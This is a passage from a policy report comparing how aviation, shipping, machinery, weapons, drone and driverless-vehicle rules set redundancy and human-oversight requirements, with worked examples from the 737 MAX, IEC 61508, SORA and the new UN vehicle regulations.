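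JATR accepted delegation in principle but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents and had not updated some of them after extending the software to low speeds. The hazard assessment reached the FAA too late to influence the design. JATR also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. The House committee was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" along with Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness.

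The FAA's review was supposed to be a second, independent check, but the FAA relied on Boeing for most of its information. JATR recommended more FAA specialists, which would help, but by Downer's argument they would probably still know less about a new system than its designers. They would be more independent if they could run their own simulator tests, including some the manufacturer had not chosen.

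Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now itself check the assumptions about human behaviour for critical design features before it delegates the safety assessment. It must also approve each employee who acts on the FAA's behalf at the manufacturer, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a fine.

The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out another part of the Act, which called for manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. Under the guidance, manufacturers that rely on a crew's response should verify that the warning will appear and that pilots will recognise it and be able to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. The FAA now states that crew action should not replace proper system design.

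These changes make a mistake like Boeing's easier to catch, but a manufacturer that passes the checks may still assume that the crew will respond correctly. The FAA still does not ask how often crews fail. Reduced-crew flying would make that assumption riskier, because one pilot would have to do what two do now.

### Experience with stable designs

Despite these weaknesses, airliners are extremely safe. In the five years before JATR's review, there was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) develops the 2009 argument that this record owes more to experience with earlier aircraft than to calculation. Manufacturers have spent about 70 years refining the same basic design.

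On this account, aircraft must fly long enough for rare faults to appear, investigators must find the causes, and designs must stay similar enough for the lessons to remain useful. For example, two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because their rectangular windows caused cracks at the corners, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Manufacturers also let others find the early faults, putting computerised "fly-by-wire" controls and composite materials into airliners only after decades of use in military aircraft.

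Concorde is the best test of the argument, because its reliability was calculated without experience of similar aircraft. Regulators devised the probability ceilings for Concorde, whose wings, materials, speed and altitude were all new to civil aviation. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate at least 50 times the recent world average. However, a single crash is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million, so Downer's conclusion that Concorde was far less reliable than ordinary airliners is plausible but not certain.

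The FAA attributes the safety record to fail-safe design combined with engineering judgment and calculation. This explanation is hard to separate from Downer's, because almost every airliner has both a fail-safe design and a long line of similar predecessors. The ban on single failures may well deserve some of the credit, since it does not depend on anyone estimating a tiny probability correctly.

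The 737 MAX fits Downer's account, though it first appears to contradict it, and shows how difficult the account is to apply. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), it was the 12th derivative of the 737, a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. But the fatal problem arose from a new program that gave an old sensor control over the stabiliser. An aircraft can look almost the same as its predecessor and still contain a change that makes past experience misleading, and the 737's long record gave people less reason to look for one.

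A new autonomous system cannot rely on this kind of record. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens no more than once in a billion hours, a fleet has to run for about three billion hours without one. This would take 68 years for 10,000 driverless cars that each drive 12 hours a day. Showing a rate of no more than one in ten million hours would take the same cars only about eight months, so a large fleet could gather useful evidence on failures in the "hazardous" range fairly quickly.

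Those hours count in full only if the system stays the same. A company that replaces its driving software every month has, in the worst case, one month of experience with the current version. It can still use evidence from older versions, as aircraft manufacturers do, but it has to show that each change leaves that evidence valid, and MCAS shows how easily such an argument can go wrong. Regulators could ask companies to keep the emergency-stop channel unchanged while they update the rest, so that at least the back-up accumulates a long record. Companies could also use new systems for the first few years where a failure does little harm, such as moving freight on private sites. Fly-by-wire controls started in a similar way, in military aircraft, where the tolerance for risk was higher.

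## Levels set by class of equipment: ships, machinery and weapons

Aviation rules set a maximum failure rate and leave the number of channels to the designer. For ships that hold their position by computer, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, instead lists the faults that a ship must survive and sets no failure rate.

Ships with dynamic positioning (DP) stay in place with thrusters instead of anchors. They drill wells, lay pipes and support divers, so a ship that drifts can damage a well or drag a diver away from the work site. IMO's *Guidelines for vessels and units with dynamic positioning (DP) systems* (2017) divide the equipment into three classes. "Position references" are systems, such as satellite receivers and acoustic beacons, that give the computer the ship's position.

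| Class | Single faults that must not move the ship | Control computers | Position references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | One | Two |
| 2 | A fault in any active part, such as a generator or thruster, or in a cable or pipe without proven protection | Two | Three |
| 3 | All of these, a fault in any other part, and a fire or flood in any one compartment | Two, plus a back-up in a separate room | Three, with one wired directly to the back-up |

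In classes 2 and 3, a single mistaken action by the crew also counts as a fault if it is reasonably likely. Spare equipment must keep the ship in place long enough to end the work safely, which for a diving ship means getting the divers back. Class 3 also requires fire-resistant walls between duplicate parts, and separate routes for their cables and pipes. The DC-10 that lost all three hydraulic systems to one explosion had too little separation of this kind.

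After analysing what would happen if the ship moved, the shipping company and its customer agree on the class that the job needs. Otherwise, the ship's flag state or the coastal state may decide. The company and the customer know the job well, but they pay for the ship, and the divers who depend on it have no formal say. The guidelines are only recommendations, which IMO invites governments to apply.

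### Why redundant ships still lose position

A ship can lose its redundancy when the weather worsens, even if all its equipment still works. Suppose a ship has six equal thrusters, three on each of two power systems, so that the worst single failure stops three of them. If the ship needs 40% of its full thrust to resist the wind and current, the remaining three thrusters can hold it in position. If the wind rises and the ship needs 60%, it can hold its position with all six thrusters but not after losing a power system.

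Ships in classes 2 and 3 run a program called consequence analysis, which continuously checks whether the ship would stay in place after the worst failure and sounds an alarm if it would not. When the alarm sounds, the crew should end the work. IMCA (2024), a trade association of offshore contractors, describes a class 2 supply vessel whose crew kept working after alarms showed that the vessel was outside its limits. The vessel was transferring cargo alongside a pipe-laying ship when gusts of around 40 knots made the larger ship's thrusters work harder. The wash from those thrusters pushed the supply vessel away, and the failure of one of its own thrusters made the problem worse.

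IMCA also collects anonymous reports of such events. IMCA's *DP Station Keeping Report Form* (2025) defines an "incident" as a loss of positioning capability and an "undesired event" as a loss of redundancy or a weakened capability. IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) counts 227 reports for 2025 up to 18 December, including 67 incidents and 119 undesired events. That is fewer than two undesired events per incident, a ratio that should be much higher if redundancy worked as designers intend.

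Crews may be less likely to report a fault that the back-up dealt with. IMCA is aware of many events that nobody reported (IMCA, 2024). Its published counts also do not separate the three classes or give the hours ships worked in each, so they cannot show how much safer class 3 is than class 2.

*An investigation and statistical analysis into the incidents and failures* (Olubitan, Loughney and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,163 incidents from 2000 to 2016. Thrusters and position references were the most common causes, at about 21% each. A false position reading can lead to a "drive-off", in which the computer wrongly calculates that the ship is out of place and uses working thrusters to push it away. Spare thrusters do not help, because they follow the same wrong command.

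IMO tries to prevent this by requiring position references that are not all of the same type. But two satellite receivers and one acoustic beacon would arguably comply, and interference with the satellite signal could cause errors in both receivers, which would then outvote the beacon.

Shared power supplies are another weakness. In an event that IMCA (2023) analysed, one failure stopped every thruster. IMCA advised crews not to feed all their battery back-ups from one switchboard, even if it is the emergency switchboard. The U.S. Coast Guard strongly recommends that class 2 and 3 ships keep their power systems disconnected from each other during critical work, so that a fault in one cannot black out the other.

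Many failures remain possible even when a ship's power systems are separate. The Marine Technology Society's guidance, *TECHOP GEN 01*, warns that many common-cause failures can black out a ship or stop all its thrusters however the crew arranges the power systems. The systems were separate in 192 of the 227 reports from 2025 and connected in only 27. This does not mean that separation is dangerous, since most ships may work that way.

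The crew may also fail to use a working back-up. IMCA's *Worst case failure preparedness* describes an event in which neither the operator nor the electrician tried to switch to the back-up positioning system. On class 3 ships, IMO requires a manual switch to the separate back-up computer, which a fault in the main system must not affect. The manual switch avoids one weakness of automatic switches but makes the back-up depend on a person. If crews remember to use the back-up nine times out of ten, it can reduce failures by at most a factor of ten, however reliable the computer is.

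### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code is voluntary and, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, was to take effect on 1 July 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

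The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) requires every ship to have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene. The master may work from a control centre on land, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. This makes the tracing condition easier to satisfy, because one identifiable person is always in charge.

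The master must also be able to override the navigation system. The override has to be simple, give control immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. A control centre must be able to hand over to another location if it fails, and two locations must never control the ship at once. Because the number of ships per person also matters, a government that has approved a centre to control one ship may need to review its approval if the company wants to add a second.

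The code also expects remote operators to be always ready to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No experiment on human attention supports such a strong assumption, but ships usually allow more time than cars. Two ships five nautical miles apart, closing at a combined 30 knots, will meet in ten minutes. A remote operator who takes a minute to understand the situation can still change course, whereas the operator in Tempe had a few seconds at most.

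If a ship leaves the conditions it can handle, it must enter a "fallback state" that its designers have planned and tested. Stopping may be acceptable in open water but dangerous in a busy shipping lane or near rocks, so the risk assessment may call for more than one independent fallback state. The ship must also be able to drop its anchor without a crew, though this helps only in shallow enough water. If no fallback state works, the company must use its contingency plans.

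For redundancy, the code combines a few fixed tests with a great deal of discretion:

- The link to the control centre must keep its full capacity after any single failure.
- After a fire in any one compartment directly linked to the ship's control, the ship must remain under control or enter a fallback state.
- The system that monitors the ship's stability must withstand single points of failure.
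- Redundant subsystems must maintain functions after component failures, including those that result from flaws in the design.

The last requirement is the most demanding. Taken literally, it calls for channels with different designs, because identical copies share their design flaws. But the code does not specify how many channels a ship needs or how different they must be. The number of protective layers must be "proportional to the risk", and the shipowner and the government work out what that means for each ship. The code is stricter than the positioning guidelines about who is in charge, but much vaguer about how much equipment must survive a fault.

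### Fault tolerance in machinery

Industrial standards are more precise. IEC 61508, the international standard for programmable safety equipment, grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, each with a maximum failure rate. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and SIL 3 less than one per ten million.

Under the standard, a design's failure rate and its hardware fault tolerance both limit the level it can achieve. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults the design can have and still perform its function. A single channel has a tolerance of zero, and two channels have a tolerance of one if either is sufficient alone.

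The tolerance a design needs depends on its "safe failure fraction", the share of failures that either leave the equipment safe or trigger a self-test in time. The table shows the highest level available to complex parts such as microprocessors. A manufacturer with good data from equipment in use can follow another route with its own minimum tolerances.

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no faults | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
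|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose an autonomous truck in a quarry has a controller that stops it when its supervisor sends a command, and the designer has set SIL 2 for this function. The controller fails 1,000 times in a billion hours. Of these failures, 800 are safe or trigger a self-test that stops the truck, and the other 200 are dangerous and remain hidden. That is one dangerous failure in five million hours, well within the limit for SIL 2. But the safe failure fraction is only 80%, so a single controller qualifies for no more than SIL 1.

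The standard lets the designer either add a second controller, which raises the tolerance to one, or improve the self-tests. If better self-tests reduced the hidden failures to 80, the fraction would rise to 92% and a single controller would be acceptable.

A designer can raise the fraction by adding parts that cause more harmless stops. With another 1,500 of these stops, 2,300 of the 2,500 failures are safe or detected, which is also 92%. The controller then qualifies for SIL 2, although it has as many hidden dangerous failures as before and the truck stops needlessly far more often.

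ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard with levels a to e, describes the structure of a safety function by category instead:

- In categories B and 1, a single fault can defeat the function. Category 1 reduces the risk by using well-tried components.
- In category 2, the machine regularly tests the function, but a fault can still defeat it between tests.
- In category 3, no single fault defeats the function, though some faults may remain hidden.
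- In category 4, the function also survives a build-up of hidden faults.

The level depends on the category, how long the parts last and how many dangerous faults the tests find. From category 2 upwards, designers must also take precautions against common-cause failures. A single channel with good tests can reach level d, the second highest.

Aviation rules would not accept self-tests in place of a second channel where a failure could be catastrophic, probably because an aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state. A quarry truck can stop when a self-test finds a fault, but if the test finds one in an airliner's only flight computer, the crew knows about the problem and still cannot fly the aircraft. Tests can replace a second channel only if the machine can stop safely as soon as a test finds a fault.

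### Supervising autonomous machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and includes rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors and quarry trucks. Each machine must have a "supervisory function" through which a person can monitor it remotely. The supervisor may use this function to control the machine only by stopping it, starting it or moving it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine works, directly or on a screen, and the machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention.

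The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. This fail-safe rule for human control suits a tractor in a field, but a similar rule for cars would have stranded many more of them in San Francisco when the mobile networks failed.

The rule does more to protect the supervisor's equipment than to ensure that someone is supervising. The regulation describes the monitoring as "non-permanent", so the supervisor need not watch all the time. The function could be active while the supervisor is asleep or busy with another machine, and the regulation does not require a second supervisor. Road rules for lane-keeping systems, by contrast, require the car to check that its driver is available.

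The regulation also sets no SIL or category for the supervisory function. It requires manufacturers to design control systems in general so that a fault in the hardware or logic does not create a hazard, and they can use technical standards to show compliance. For the quarry truck, the law therefore requires a stop command, but whether one controller is enough to carry it out depends on a standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

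### Mines with a back-up

The 1996 amendment to Protocol II of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets a numerical redundancy level. It covers landmines, including anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Parties to the 1997 Ottawa treaty may not use anti-personnel mines at all, but the protocol still matters for states outside that treaty.

Each scattered anti-personnel mine must have a mechanism that makes it blow itself up and a back-up that makes it inactive, for example when its battery runs out. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to blow themselves up within 30 days. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

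Let $A$ be the failure of the self-destruct mechanism and $B$ the failure of the back-up. A mine remains dangerous only if both fail, so the protocol requires

$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le 0.001$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that the back-up fails when self-destruction has already failed. If $P(A)$ is at its limit of 0.1, $P(B \mid A)$ can be at most 0.01. The back-up may therefore fail in no more than 1% of the cases where it is needed. With a better self-destruct mechanism that fails only 2% of the time, the back-up could fail in 5% of those cases. Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may still be dangerous after 30 days, but only one after 120.

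This calculation does not assume that the two mechanisms fail independently. The limit applies to mines in which both have failed, for whatever reason, so a manufacturer cannot show compliance by multiplying the two failure rates and ignoring shared causes. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines, the maximum allowed, no more than one in 100 of those failures may have a cause that also defeats the back-up.

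Using a battery makes this easier. A flat battery may stop the mine from destroying itself, but it also stops the mine from working. A shared fault would normally threaten both the self-destruct mechanism and its back-up, but this one does the back-up's job. Designers of other systems could look for back-ups that work this way, such as brakes that engage when the power fails.

The required reliability levels are also low enough to test. If 3,000 mines went through a representative trial and none still worked after 120 days, the manufacturer could be 95% confident of meeting the limit of one in 1,000. By contrast, confirming an aircraft's one-in-a-billion rate takes about three billion hours of testing. A trial may not reproduce mud, frost or years of storage, but an inspector can compare its result directly with the legal limit.

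The protocol is less strict about other scattered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines. It requires a self-destruct or similar mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and sets no failure rates. Even the stricter rule limits only how long a mine stays dangerous. While the mine is active, neither mechanism stops a child from setting it off as easily as a soldier can.

### Autonomous weapons without a level

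The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. It still requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the 2012 version, a weapon that could not finish an attack within the intended time had to break it off or prompt an operator for further input. The new version keeps that rule and extends it to attacks that cannot be finished within the intended area. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.

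The directive requires a weapon to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended attack. Unlike the mines protocol, it does not specify a failure rate or a second mechanism. A developer could therefore comply by building a single, very reliable abort system. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, and they could ask for a back-up. But the directive sets no minimum level of redundancy for them to enforce, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

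The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the same convention as the mines protocol. In 2023 the group of government experts agreed that states must, when necessary, limit the targets of such weapons and the duration, area and scale of their use. Its chair's draft of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group was mandated to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding rule.

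Neither the directive nor these two UN texts set a redundancy level. Limits on time and area reduce the harm a weapon can do after losing contact with its operator, but they do not require a second way to stop it. "Context-appropriate" control resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach, which matches human control to the weapon and its use. However, it lacks their rules for deciding which uses need more control.

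This vagueness is partly political, but failures are also harder to define for autonomous weapons, and a failure rate means little without an agreed definition of failure. Anyone can check whether a mine still works after 120 days or whether a ship has left its position. But whether a weapon attacked the wrong target may depend on what the commander intended, what the sensors detected and whether the expected military gain justified the harm to civilians.

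Some of a weapon's functions are easier to define. Negotiators could require a loitering weapon to disarm itself when its time runs out or its link fails. No more than one in 100 would be allowed to fail to do so, and a separate back-up would have to leave no more than one in 1,000 armed an hour later. The back-up could then fail in at most 10% of the cases where the first mechanism had failed, and about 3,000 successful tests would be enough to support the overall figure. The rule would limit how long a weapon can threaten people without supervision, but it would not prevent an attack on the wrong target before the time ran out.

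## Levels set by the operation or argued by the manufacturer: drones and driverless vehicles

European rules grade each drone operation of intermediate risk. The redundancy a drone needs depends on where it flies, because a crash that usually hurts nobody in an empty field could kill someone in a town. The grading method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) also lists contributors from Wing, DJI, Zipline and other drone companies, which have to meet the requirements they helped to write. EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the European Union's current version of SORA.

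JARUS set a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, counting only people not involved in the flight, so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. Because the target is per hour, a company with 1,000 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year could meet it and still kill almost one person a year.

### How SORA sets the level

The operator first determines the ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density beneath its route and a surrounding buffer. A tenfold rise in density usually raises the class by one. The air risk class reflects how often the drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. It runs from a, for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use, to d, for the busiest airspace.

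Together the two classes give one of six assurance levels. In EASA's matrix the risks do not add up, and the level is simply the higher of the two that they call for:

| Level | Ground class that calls for it | Air class that calls for it | Highest rate of losing control | Who vouches for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1–2 | a | 1 in 10 hours | The designer |
| II | 3 | b | 1 in 100 hours | The designer |
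| III | 4 | None | 1 in 1,000 hours | The designer |
| IV | 5 | c | 1 in 10,000 hours | EASA, in a design verification report |
| V | 6 | None | 1 in 100,000 hours | EASA, in a type certificate |
| VI | 7 | d | 1 in a million hours | EASA, in a type certificate |

Losing control means getting into a situation that the crew's contingency procedures cannot handle. The rates for levels IV to VI come from EASA's design requirements, and those for levels I to III follow from the test hours the agency accepts as proof. A flight with a ground risk class above 7 falls outside SORA and into a category with rules closer to those for crewed aircraft.

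The level determines how robustly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, which cover the drone's design, control link, crew and maintenance. Robustness depends on how well a measure works and how strong the evidence for it is, and the weaker of the two sets the rating. A declaration is generally enough for low robustness. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and high robustness requires the authority or a body it appoints to verify the claim. An excellent back-up is therefore rated as low robustness if the operator supports it only with a declaration.

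### The same drone over farmland and over a town

Suppose a delivery drone is 2.5 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second and is heavy enough to break through a roof. Over large farms with fewer than five people per square kilometre, its ground class is 3. If it seldom meets crewed aircraft there, its air class is b and the flight is at level II. Over a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, its ground class is 6 and the flight is at level V, whether the air class is b or c. Over the town, where the population density can be 1,000 times higher, the drone is allowed to lose control only a thousandth as often.

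| | Farmland (level II) | Town (level V) |
|---|---|---|
| Single failures | The designer normally need not show the authority what they would do | None may lead to a death |
| Control link | Unlicensed radio frequencies may be acceptable | Licensed frequencies only |
| Outside services, such as satellite positioning | The operator declares that they are adequate | The authority verifies that they are adequate |
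| Automatic protection from pilot errors | The designer need not demonstrate it | High robustness |
| Recovery after a human error | The designer need not demonstrate it | Medium robustness |

The ban on fatal single failures is the biggest change in redundancy. To comply, the designer would probably need a second flight computer, a second power supply and enough rotors to keep the drone in the air after one stops. The ban is stricter than the one for airliners in one respect, because EASA counts a drone failure as catastrophic if it could kill one person, while an airliner failure generally counts as catastrophic only if it could kill two or more.

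EASA's requirements for the control link cover its performance and frequencies but do not specify a second link. One link may be enough if the drone can land safely by itself when it loses contact. If losing contact could kill someone, the ban on single failures would rule out a design with only one link.

EASA has also proposed limits on the rate of catastrophic failures at the highest levels, including one per 100 million hours at level VI. In a summer 2024 consultation, several commenters called these limits arbitrary and too strict compared with those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that the limits follow from SORA's safety targets.

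The farmland flight can still need a back-up that the town flight does not. EASA requires the operator to consider where the drone might crash if it flew away. For this drone, that is anywhere within 5.4 kilometres, the distance it covers in three minutes at top speed. If that area averages between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre, the farmland flight, at level II, needs "medium" containment, which means no single failure may take the drone outside its buffer. An independent system that ends the flight at the boundary would meet this requirement. The town flight, at level V, needs only "low" containment because the drone is already much less likely to go out of control.

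### How an operator can lower the level

A parachute can lower the town flight's level, which is otherwise V. A parachute with medium robustness lowers the ground class from 6 to 5, which puts the flight at level IV. The drone then needs a design verification report instead of a type certificate, and the explicit ban on fatal single failures no longer applies to its systems, though EASA still expects its requirements as a whole to prevent such failures. A parachute with high robustness lowers the ground class to 4. The flight is then at level III if its air class is b, or level IV if its air class is c, because in class c the air risk decides the level.

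This flexibility is useful because a parachute may protect people on the ground better and more cheaply than a third flight computer. But a parachute does little to prevent a collision with a helicopter, and a drone descending under one can drift, so the operator has to recalculate the buffer.

An operator can also lower the level by flying when fewer people are around, or by underestimating how many there are. Census maps can show a shopping district as almost empty because few people live there. EASA therefore wants authorities to designate the maps that operators use. It also tells operators not to change which area counts as the surroundings by adding airspace they do not intend to use.

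Operators can also qualify for riskier flights by building up flight hours without a loss of control. After $n$ such hours, an operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of loss of control is below about $3/n$ per hour. EASA accordingly asks for 30 hours of successful tests at level I, 300 at level II and 3,000 at level III. In its example, an operator approved to fly at level II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre completes 3,000 hours without losing control. The operator may then fly at level III over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, if everything else stays the same and the new area brings no unaddressed hazards.

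At the same rate, level IV would take 30,000 hours and level V 300,000. EASA does not consider the method feasible from level IV upwards, so the evidence has to come from analysis of the design. The safety evidence for dangerous flights therefore relies more on redundancy calculations, as it does for airliners, and has the same weakness, because those calculations depend on an assumption about how independent the channels are.

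SORA also gives little guidance on many drones failing together. EASA recommends looking for common-cause failures and consulting the authority when drones fly in formation, as in light shows. But neither risk class depends on how many drones the operator has. A faulty software update could disable a whole delivery fleet over a town, even though each flight had the correct level.

A high SORA level does not guarantee that a person can intervene. The levels limit how often people die, and a drone could reach level VI with several computers and no human back-up. One remote pilot must be responsible for each flight, which helps to satisfy the tracing condition, but EASA accepts that some highly automated drones may fly without letting the pilot intervene.

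### American rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight

*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most commercial operators in the United States have needed an individual waiver to fly a drone out of sight under Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules. A waiver can suit one operation well, but Part 107 has no scale like SORA's from which an applicant could work out in advance which back-ups to install.

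In August 2025 the FAA proposed standing rules, called Part 108. The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes them as performance-based and notes that drones still could not carry people. The trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that flights would have to stay at or below 400 feet and start from sites with controlled access. The training company Pilot Institute's guide *Part 108 Explained* says that operations that need a certificate would be categorized by population density. These categories resemble SORA's ground risk class.

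The main dispute is about air risk. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, says the FAA missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 because of a provision on whether a drone or a crewed aircraft must give way at low altitude. Under SORA, a drone that flies out of its remote pilot's sight needs better means of detecting and avoiding other aircraft as the airspace gets busier. Giving drones the right of way would shift some of the work of avoiding collisions to the pilots of crewed aircraft, who may not be able to see the drones.

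Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House on 10 July 2026. Its contents were not yet public and may differ from the proposal.

### The safety case for driverless vehicles

The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles have no equivalent of SORA's six levels. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which set similar requirements for countries with different legal systems.

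Both require a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March 2026 meeting that the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

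For the brakes, a manufacturer might claim that the car can stop after any single fault. It could argue that either of two brake units can stop the car and that each has its own power supply. The evidence would include a wiring analysis and tests in which engineers disable one unit at a time. An assessor could ask whether both units take their commands from the same computer. If they do, the claim is false, and the manufacturer has to change the design or make a narrower claim.

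UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. It must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The vehicle must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor and report how the vehicle performs after sale.

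### What the UN rules require when something fails

The rules cover normal driving, critical situations and failures of the driving system. After a serious failure, the vehicle must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition". Shortly before the vote, negotiators proposed using this term in parts of the GTR that had referred to a "minimal risk manoeuvre". The change would put the emphasis on the state the vehicle ends up in. One table in the GTR also includes a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, the same figure as in the older lane-keeping regulation.

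The provision closest to a redundancy requirement concerns documentation. An amendment to the GTR, proposed two weeks before the vote, covers how each driving feature responds to failures, "including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions", in the summary by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). These responses protect people in different ways:

| Response | Example |
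|---|---|
| Fallback | A simple second computer brings the car to a stop |
| Redundancy | A second steering motor lets the car finish its trip |
| Diversity | Radar detects obstacles when glare blinds the cameras |
| Removal of functions | The car stops changing lanes after a side sensor fails |

As summarised, the provision calls for a description but sets no minimum. A manufacturer could meet it by relying on fallback alone and describing that fully. The car would still have to pose no unreasonable risk, so an assessor could reject a design with too little redundancy. But the assessor would have to explain why the risk is unreasonable, with no number or required second channel to cite.

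The reporting rules require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that has a conflict with other traffic on the way to that condition. SAE also noted that they need not report one that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, because the rules do not define an unsafe place. Unless another reporting duty applies, a car that stops on rail tracks could therefore count as a success. California, by contrast, asks specifically about rail tracks in its reports on stranded cars.

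### Where and when the rules apply

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 in every member country that has neither objected nor opted out. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force earlier, about a month after the vote.

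Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The GTR belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China. It binds manufacturers only once a country has written it into national law. China says its rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. The United States planned to publish the draft for public comment. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so an American version would not necessarily require an authority to approve the safety case before sale.

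### User-in-charge and licensed operator in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes vehicles with a "user-in-charge" from those without one. A user-in-charge sits where they can take control, must be fit to drive, and must take over when the car signals them to. The car must give them enough time to do so and be able to stay safe if they do not respond. The user-in-charge is generally not liable for how the car drives itself.

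A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, a company that oversees its journeys and deals with problems. The passengers have no duty to take over and may not be able to drive. With or without a user-in-charge, another company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Under the Act, self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

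The split makes the tracing condition easier to satisfy, because the law identifies the responsible person or company before anything goes wrong. But a licensed operator is an organisation, and passengers in a stalled car need one of its employees to be free to help. The Act does not say how many vehicles one employee may supervise, though detailed regulations could set a limit. In 2025 the government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

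### The case for letting the manufacturer argue

A fixed requirement can call for the wrong redundancy. If the law had required two driving computers, Cruise could have complied by installing a second, identical computer in the car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A good safety case would also have had to cover the parts that failed, which were the map, the sensors and the rules for what to do after a collision.

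The right amount of redundancy also varies too much for a single number. A shuttle that travels at 15 km/h on a private road can usually brake to a halt in its lane, while a lorry on a motorway may need to keep steering for another half minute. Regulation No. 185 covers both, and a level strict enough for the lorry would add unnecessary cost to the shuttle. Designs also change faster than UN rules, and this regulation took about ten years to negotiate.

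A written argument can also be harder to game than a formula. Under the machinery standard IEC 61508, a designer can reach a higher level by adding parts that cause harmless stops. An assessor who reads a safety case can ask whether those parts make anyone safer. The manufacturer also commits to specific claims that investigators can compare with what happens on the road.

### The case against

These advantages depend on assessors able and willing to challenge the manufacturer, and some authorities will do this better than others. At a meeting in January 2026, Britain explained that a provision on the competence of approval authorities applies only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it. A manufacturer could therefore apply to the most lenient authority and sell the vehicle in countries whose experts would have asked harder questions.

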